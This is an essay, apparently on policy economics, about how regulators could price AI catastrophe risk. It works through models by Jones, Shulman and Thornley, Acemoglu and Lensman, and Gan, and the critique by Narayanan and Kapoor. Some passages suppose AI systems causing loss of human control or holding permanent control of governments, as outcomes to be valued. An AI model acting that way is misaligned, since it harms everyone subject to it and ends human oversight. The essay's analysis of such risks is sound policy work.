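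The law came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. Most of the high-risk rules, due to apply from August 2026, will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. Lawmakers also added bans covering AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, which take effect in December 2026, without needing a price for the harm. The victims of such material are easier to picture than a person rejected by a badly tested hiring system, which may explain the difference in treatment better than anything in the Commission's tables.

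## What a number does to the case about AI catastrophe

The European Commission could propose the AI Act without putting a monetary value on its benefits because it did not calculate net benefits. An agency that has to report net benefits has less freedom. The harm it most wants to prevent may be a catastrophe, such as the release of a virus designed with an AI system's help, or the loss of human control over AI. Nobody has observed such an event. If the agency gives no figure for the harm, officials may ignore the risk, but if it gives one, a guess may outweigh everything else in the analysis. Economists have published several attempts at a figure since 2023.

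### One rule, with and without the figure

Suppose a rule on the most capable AI systems costs $2 billion a year and might avert a catastrophe that kills 10 million people. At an illustrative $13 million per statistical life, the loss would be $130 trillion. The rule's yearly benefit is $130 trillion multiplied by how much the rule lowers the yearly probability of the catastrophe.

| Cut in the yearly probability | Benefit | Net benefit |
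|---|---|---|
| Left blank | None shown | −$2 billion |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $130 million | −$1.87 billion |
| 1 in 65,000 | $2 billion | 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $13 billion | $11 billion |
| 1 in 100 | $1.3 trillion | About $1.3 trillion |

If the catastrophe line is left blank, the rule shows a loss of $2 billion, just as it would if the catastrophe were impossible. A break-even analysis makes the rule look much better, because the rule only has to cut the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 65,000 to be worth its cost. If all the victims were among the 330 million people in the United States, that cut would lower each person's yearly chance of dying by about 1 in 2 million, at a cost of about $6 each, which many people would pay.

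But an official still has to judge whether the rule achieves the cut, with very little evidence. If the cut could be anywhere from one in a million to one in a hundred, the rule's net benefit runs from a loss of $1.87 billion to a gain of $1.3 trillion, which doesn't show whether the rule is worthwhile. Averaging the range doesn't help much. Even if the official is nearly sure that the low figure is right, a 1 in 700 chance that the high figure is right would be enough to justify the rule. The result therefore depends on how much weight she gives to the top of the range, and she has no data to set that weight. Weitzman's theorem about climate change describes the extreme form of this problem.

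The range would be narrower if we knew the yearly probability of catastrophe and whether the rule might raise it. A rule can't remove more risk than exists, so if the probability is only 1 in 100,000, even a rule that removed all of it would be worth $1.3 billion and would fail a cost-benefit test. If the probability is 1 in 1,000, the rule needs to remove only about 1.5 per cent of it to pass. But the rule might also raise the risk, for example by driving development to less careful companies. If it were as likely to add 1 in 1,000 to the probability as to subtract 1 in 1,000, the expected benefit would be zero, however many people the catastrophe would kill.

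### Extinction risk traded for growth

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has asked how much risk of extinction would be worth accepting in return for faster growth. In the simplest model in Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by a rate *g* and carries a probability δ of killing everyone. Society should continue as long as

δ × *v* < *g*

where *v* is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so *v* is about 6. With growth of 10 per cent and a risk of 1 per cent, another year of AI costs 6 per cent of consumption and brings 10 per cent, so society should go on. At a risk of 2 per cent, the cost is 12 per cent and society should stop at once.

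People value their lives more as they get richer, so *v* rises, and in the first case society stops using the AI when *v* reaches 10. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, which economists call risk aversion. With risk aversion of 1, society runs the AI for 40 years and becomes 55 times richer, with a one-in-three chance of extinction. With risk aversion of 2, it stops after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57 per cent and the accumulated risk is 4 per cent.

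Jones called his yearly risks of 1 and 2 per cent "completely made up". In a richer model, he avoided choosing a risk and instead calculated the largest one-off chance of extinction that society should accept.

| Risk aversion | AI raises growth from 2% to 10% | The same, and AI halves the death rate | AI brings unlimited consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
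| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

Most of the variation comes from risk aversion, which economists usually put above 1, and from medicine. Halving the death rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent a year would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Saved lives offset lost ones directly, whereas extra consumption matters less as people get richer.

Giving more weight to the future can either lower or raise the acceptable risk of AI catastrophe. With unlimited consumption and risk aversion of 2, a much lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change in the discount rate raises the acceptable risk from about 30 to 91 per cent, because future people would live longer too. An official could therefore use the same model to defend banning AI or accepting the risk, depending on whether she thinks AI will cure diseases.

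### A spending target that depends on a factor of ten

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) took the development of AI as given and asked how much to spend on making it safer. He began with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 per cent of GDP, mostly by staying at home, in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3 per cent of those at risk. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large.

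At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of GDP per head. To turn this into a budget, Jones multiplied three things:

*s*/(1 − *s*) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life

Here *s* is the share of GDP to spend, and the value of life is about 180 times yearly consumption. If spending 1 per cent more lowers the risk by 0.01 per cent of its current level, the effectiveness is 0.01, and *s* is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or about 1.8 per cent of GDP.

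Jones's full model assumes a 1 per cent chance of extinction after ten years. It also assumes that spending could remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. With these inputs, he calculated that the best level of spending is 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years. Counting future people equal in number to those alive now raises it to 29.5 per cent. He also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random, including risks from zero to 2 per cent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP and was zero in a third of the runs.

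The 15.8 per cent looks too high on Jones's own figures. He values removing all the removable risk at about 60 per cent of one year's GDP. But spending 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 158 per cent of one year's GDP and removes only two-thirds of that risk.

The cause seems to be how the March 2025 version of the paper counts the ten years. Jones recommends spending if

effectiveness × years × willingness to pay > 1

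which is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3 in his main case. Ten years of spending do buy about ten times as much safety as one year, but they also cost ten times as much, so the ten should cancel. That leaves 0.3, and the best amount to spend is zero. The simulations use the same equation.

Even with all ten years of cost counted, spending is worthwhile by the same method once the risk exceeds about 2.4 per cent, and at a risk of 5 per cent the best amount is about 8 per cent of GDP a year. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. On the corrected count, readers can no longer ignore the disagreement among experts, as they could when a risk of 1 per cent justified enormous spending on Jones's count.

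Jones told Gilson (2026), for an article published by Stanford's business school, that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reached a similarly large figure by a different method. They estimated that society should be willing to give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year to avoid the risk, even at a probability near 1 per cent, which they associate with the sceptical computer scientist Yann LeCun. The 10 per cent figure assumes that the payment makes safety certain. They conclude from it that society spends far too little on AI safety research, but this follows only if the research works.

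### A case built on American deaths alone

*How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Shulman and Thornley, is the attempt closest to what a US agency would do. They set aside the value of future generations, since many voters don't share the view that it should dominate policy, and argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies more spending.

Shulman and Thornley start with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risks over the next century, which are 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. Together these make about 17 per cent a century, or 1.85 per cent a decade. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Since the world has fewer than 9 billion, the average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in one in the next ten years.

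They then propose a package of measures against all three risks, costing under $400 billion over a decade, and claim it would cut the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

- American lives saved: 0.055 per cent × 330 million = 181,500
- Value at $7 million each: $1.27 trillion
- Value today, if all the benefit comes after ten years and the discount rate is 7 per cent: $646 billion

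The benefit is about 1.6 times the cost. This estimate uses a low price for a life and a high discount rate, so it is cautious in those respects. With $11.8 million per life, a 3 per cent discount rate and a cut of 0.5 points, which the analysis describes as more likely, the benefit is over 20 times the cost.

The 0.1-point reduction in risk is the weakest part of the argument. To defend it, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds consistent with current evidence, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This restates the number more vividly but gives no evidence for it. On their cautious figures, the package breaks even at about 1 in 1,600, which leaves little room for error. With the higher price and lower discount rate, it breaks even at about 1 in 4,000.

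The package also provides little information about AI on its own, because AI safety and governance account for up to $10 billion of its $319.6 billion cost and most of the rest goes to pandemics. Alone, the AI part would need to cut the risk by about 1 in 65,000 over the decade, which happens to be the same threshold as in the $2 billion example.

Shulman and Thornley make a better argument about pandemics. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics of that size have come about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance of another from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures they propose would cost. This calculation doesn't require forecasting an unprecedented event. Nobody can make the same argument about AI, because no AI disaster of that size has happened.

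### How fast to adopt a dangerous technology

Acemoglu and Lensman, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, left the size of the catastrophe as a variable. In Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, each sector of the economy chooses between an old technology and a new one that grows faster but may turn out to be disastrous. If the disaster comes, some sectors that adopted the new technology can't go back. A sector should adopt only when

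yearly gain in output > yearly chance of disaster × chance of being stuck × total loss if stuck

The total loss includes the old technology's output from then on and the net damage done by the new one.

In an invented example, a sector produces $1 billion a year with the old technology and $2 billion with AI. After a disaster, AI would do $4 billion of damage a year, leaving a net loss of $2 billion. The discount rate is 5 per cent, and the old technology grows by 1 per cent a year and AI by 3 per cent. A sector stuck with AI after a disaster would lose the old technology's output, worth 1/0.04 = $25 billion, and suffer net damage worth 2/0.02 = $100 billion, for a total of $125 billion. If the chance of disaster is 1 per cent a year and half of sectors would be stuck, the expected loss is $0.625 billion a year. This is less than the $1 billion gain from AI, so the sector should adopt it.

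If AI instead grows by 4 per cent a year, the net damage is worth 2/0.01 = $200 billion and the expected loss rises to $1.125 billion, so the sector should wait. The paper's most surprising result is that faster progress can be a reason to adopt more slowly. This depends on the assumption that damage grows in step with the technology's abilities. The argument is weaker if societies get better at containing the damage as the technology improves.

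In the model, each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming, so adoption starts slowly and speeds up. Firms that bear only part of the damage adopt too fast, so a tax or a temporary ban in the most dangerous sectors can help.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume people learn about the danger at the same speed however widely they use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, finds that if people learn by using AI, faster adoption is generally better, particularly if society can reverse course, because harms come to light sooner. Gans's argument suits frequent, small harms, such as errors in hiring software, but suits extinction badly because nobody would be left to apply the lesson.

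### A limit on risk instead of a price

Work from 2026 has moved from putting a monetary value on catastrophe to limiting its probability. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has proposed that outside assessors cap the existential risk each leading company may take, for example at 1 per cent a month. A company that stayed at that cap for a year would have about an 11 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe.

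Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asked whether a government could keep such a limit without delaying development by more than a year, about the time a rival would need to catch up. He took his numbers from the AI Futures Project's judgements, including a 75 per cent chance of losing control of AI if development runs at full speed for 18 months. The most advanced system in that scenario is about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows. Safety researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times, and each halving takes 2.9 months even with all of a company's computing power, for a total of about 17 months. The company has 30 months in all, so the plan is impossible if safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes.

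Meeting both promises takes somewhat more than that minimum. At the lowest productivity for which Gan's plan works, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8 per cent, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received from AI services over five years. Gan doesn't convert the risk and the lost services into a common measure, so readers have to decide for themselves whether the trade is a good one. It is also strange to call an 8 per cent chance of losing control safe, since it is thousands of times larger than the reduction in risk that would justify the $2 billion rule.

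Gan observes that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. The same gap appears in Jones's formula, as the effectiveness of spending, and in Shulman and Thornley's, as the 0.1 points. This gap resembles the missing dose-response curve for a toxic chemical. Economists have a price for a death, and experts will offer a probability of catastrophe, but a regulator also needs to know how much a particular measure would change that probability.

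Some arguments for regulation need neither figure. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that race to build human-level AI and divide their resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed, and disaster becomes more likely when the technology arrives. Above a critical market size, companies keep racing even though each expects winning to leave it worse off. The paper can therefore show that a market may take more risk than its own members want, but not how much a government should pay to stop it.

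### What the figure crowds out

Assigning a dollar value to the catastrophe fills the blank in the analysis but creates other problems. Suppose the $2 billion rule has two versions, and one of them also prevents $500 million of fraud a year. Analysts think the fraud version cuts the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 10,000 and the other by 1.1 in 10,000. The difference between these guesses is worth $1.3 billion, so the version that doesn't prevent fraud ranks higher, even though the fraud benefit is well measured and no one can tell a cut of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1.1 in 10,000.

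The agency could avoid this by treating the two guesses as equal, which is sensible when the evidence can't distinguish between them. But a table that lists $13 billion beside $14.3 billion doesn't show officials that they should do so.

A price also favours harms that economists can count in deaths or dollars. The main attempts differ in which harms they include.

| Source | What counts as the loss | What gets no price |
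|---|---|---|
| Jones, 2023 | Everyone's death | Harms that people survive |
| Jones, 2025 | Deaths of people alive today | Harms that people survive, and future generations in the main estimate |
| Shulman and Thornley | American deaths in an event that kills 5 billion people | Deaths abroad, smaller disasters, future generations |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Damage in each sector, as a sum of money | Anything that can't be expressed as lost output |
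| Gan | Permanent loss of human control, as a probability | The loss of control itself |

If AI made everyone rich and healthy but left a few people, or the AI systems themselves, in permanent control of every government, Jones's models would treat this as a complete success, because nobody dies and consumption rises enormously. Acemoglu and Lensman include disinformation that harms democracy among the damages they mean, but their formula requires a dollar value for it, which they don't estimate.

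Ord's 10 per cent is the chance that AI destroys humanity's long-term potential, which could happen without mass deaths if people permanently lost control. Shulman and Thornley add this figure to the chance of an event that kills 5 billion, in effect assuming that every such outcome is deadly. If only half of them were, the AI part of their estimate would be twice as high as it should be, and correcting it would drop the other half from the analysis.

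*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey from late 2025 in which 272 AI experts rated 24 risks. The experts thought 18 of the risks each had more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if things went on as usual. Even with practical safeguards, five stayed above 10 per cent, including the concentration of power.

These percentages are hard to use in a cost-benefit analysis, because the researchers' examples of catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. At $13 million per life, a million deaths come to $13 trillion, 130 times the financial threshold. A 10 per cent chance of catastrophe could therefore mean an expected loss of $10 billion or of $1.3 trillion. Neither threshold works for the concentration of power, which might kill no one and cause little financial loss.

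All of these models also assume that a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals would harm people, which is the claim that most needs evidence. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) points out that work like Jones's takes this for granted. An economist who doubts it would have to lower the probability of catastrophe, and the models give no basis for choosing how much.

### Should policy use the probabilities?

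Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who often criticise exaggerated claims about AI, think governments shouldn't rely on these probabilities at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they warn that speculation "gets laundered through pseudo-quantification". They accept that governments that wait for concrete evidence of the danger may act too late. But governments have to set priorities, and they don't plan for an alien invasion just because nobody can rule one out.

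The objection is to forecasts of rare, unique or distant events in systems that aren't purely physical. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from known laws, but nobody has such laws for how companies, governments and future AI systems behave. There are also no past cases to count, so forecasters have only expert opinion to rely on.

The pricing attempts support this objection. Jones made up his yearly risks. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that machine learning researchers gave implausibly different answers in one survey when the questions were slightly reworded. They reply that their estimates needn't be accurate and often only have to exceed some low value. That is a good defence for their pandemic measures. For AI, the effect of the measure has to exceed a threshold, and a survey about the chance of extinction doesn't estimate that effect.

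The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that refusing to give a number also implies one. Masur and Posner made this argument about regulation in general, and it applies to the $2 billion rule. An official who rejects the rule because its costs exceed its benefits acts as if it cuts the probability of catastrophe by less than 1 in 65,000. She may never have thought about that figure, and it may be wrong.

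This is true but proves less than it seems to. The implied number is only a limit on what one rule achieves, at one price per life, and it holds only if she decided by weighing costs against benefits. She could put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent and still reject a rule that does nothing about it. She may also have rejected it for lack of legal authority. Her choice therefore doesn't reveal how likely she thinks catastrophe is, though critics can fairly ask whether she thinks 1 in 65,000 is too much to expect from the rule.

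Narayanan and Kapoor argue that policies restricting AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. If nobody can estimate the danger reliably, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident in their claim either.

Their positive advice is more useful. They favour policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is tiny. Suppose the $2 billion rule also prevented $1.5 billion of ordinary cybercrime a year. To break even, it would then need to cut the probability of catastrophe by only 1 in 260,000. If it prevented $2 billion of cybercrime, it would break even without any estimate of that probability. But this advice excludes any costly rule whose only benefit is to avert a catastrophe, which has the same effect as counting the unquantified benefit as zero.

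Defenders of forecasting add that writing down a probability lets others check who predicts well. This works for frequent or near-term events, such as an AI system passing a test. It can't work for extinction, and people who predict frequent or near-term events well may not be good at predicting extinction.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, takes a position between the two sides. He accepts that experts' guesses may be the best evidence available, but points out that officials don't have to ask for them as probabilities, and he recommends other tools for handling uncertainty. The worst-case comparison described earlier is a tool of this kind, although it needs an estimate of how bad the worst case would be.

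Some lawmakers have wanted experts' numbers on catastrophic risk. A bill that reached the US Senate's calendar in 2022 called for the President to send Congress a detailed assessment of global catastrophic risks, including experts' estimates. The European Commission's staff used no such estimates when they assessed the AI Act in 2021 and, in 2025, the delay to its high-risk rules.

The AI Futures Project's cap would go much further than an assessment, because a company would have to slow down whenever the assessors' estimate went above 1 per cent a month. An estimate that was too high would cost the company and its customers money, while one that was too low would expose everyone else to the danger. Companies would therefore have a strong motive to dispute every estimate, and the assessors would have no past catastrophes to cite in its defence.
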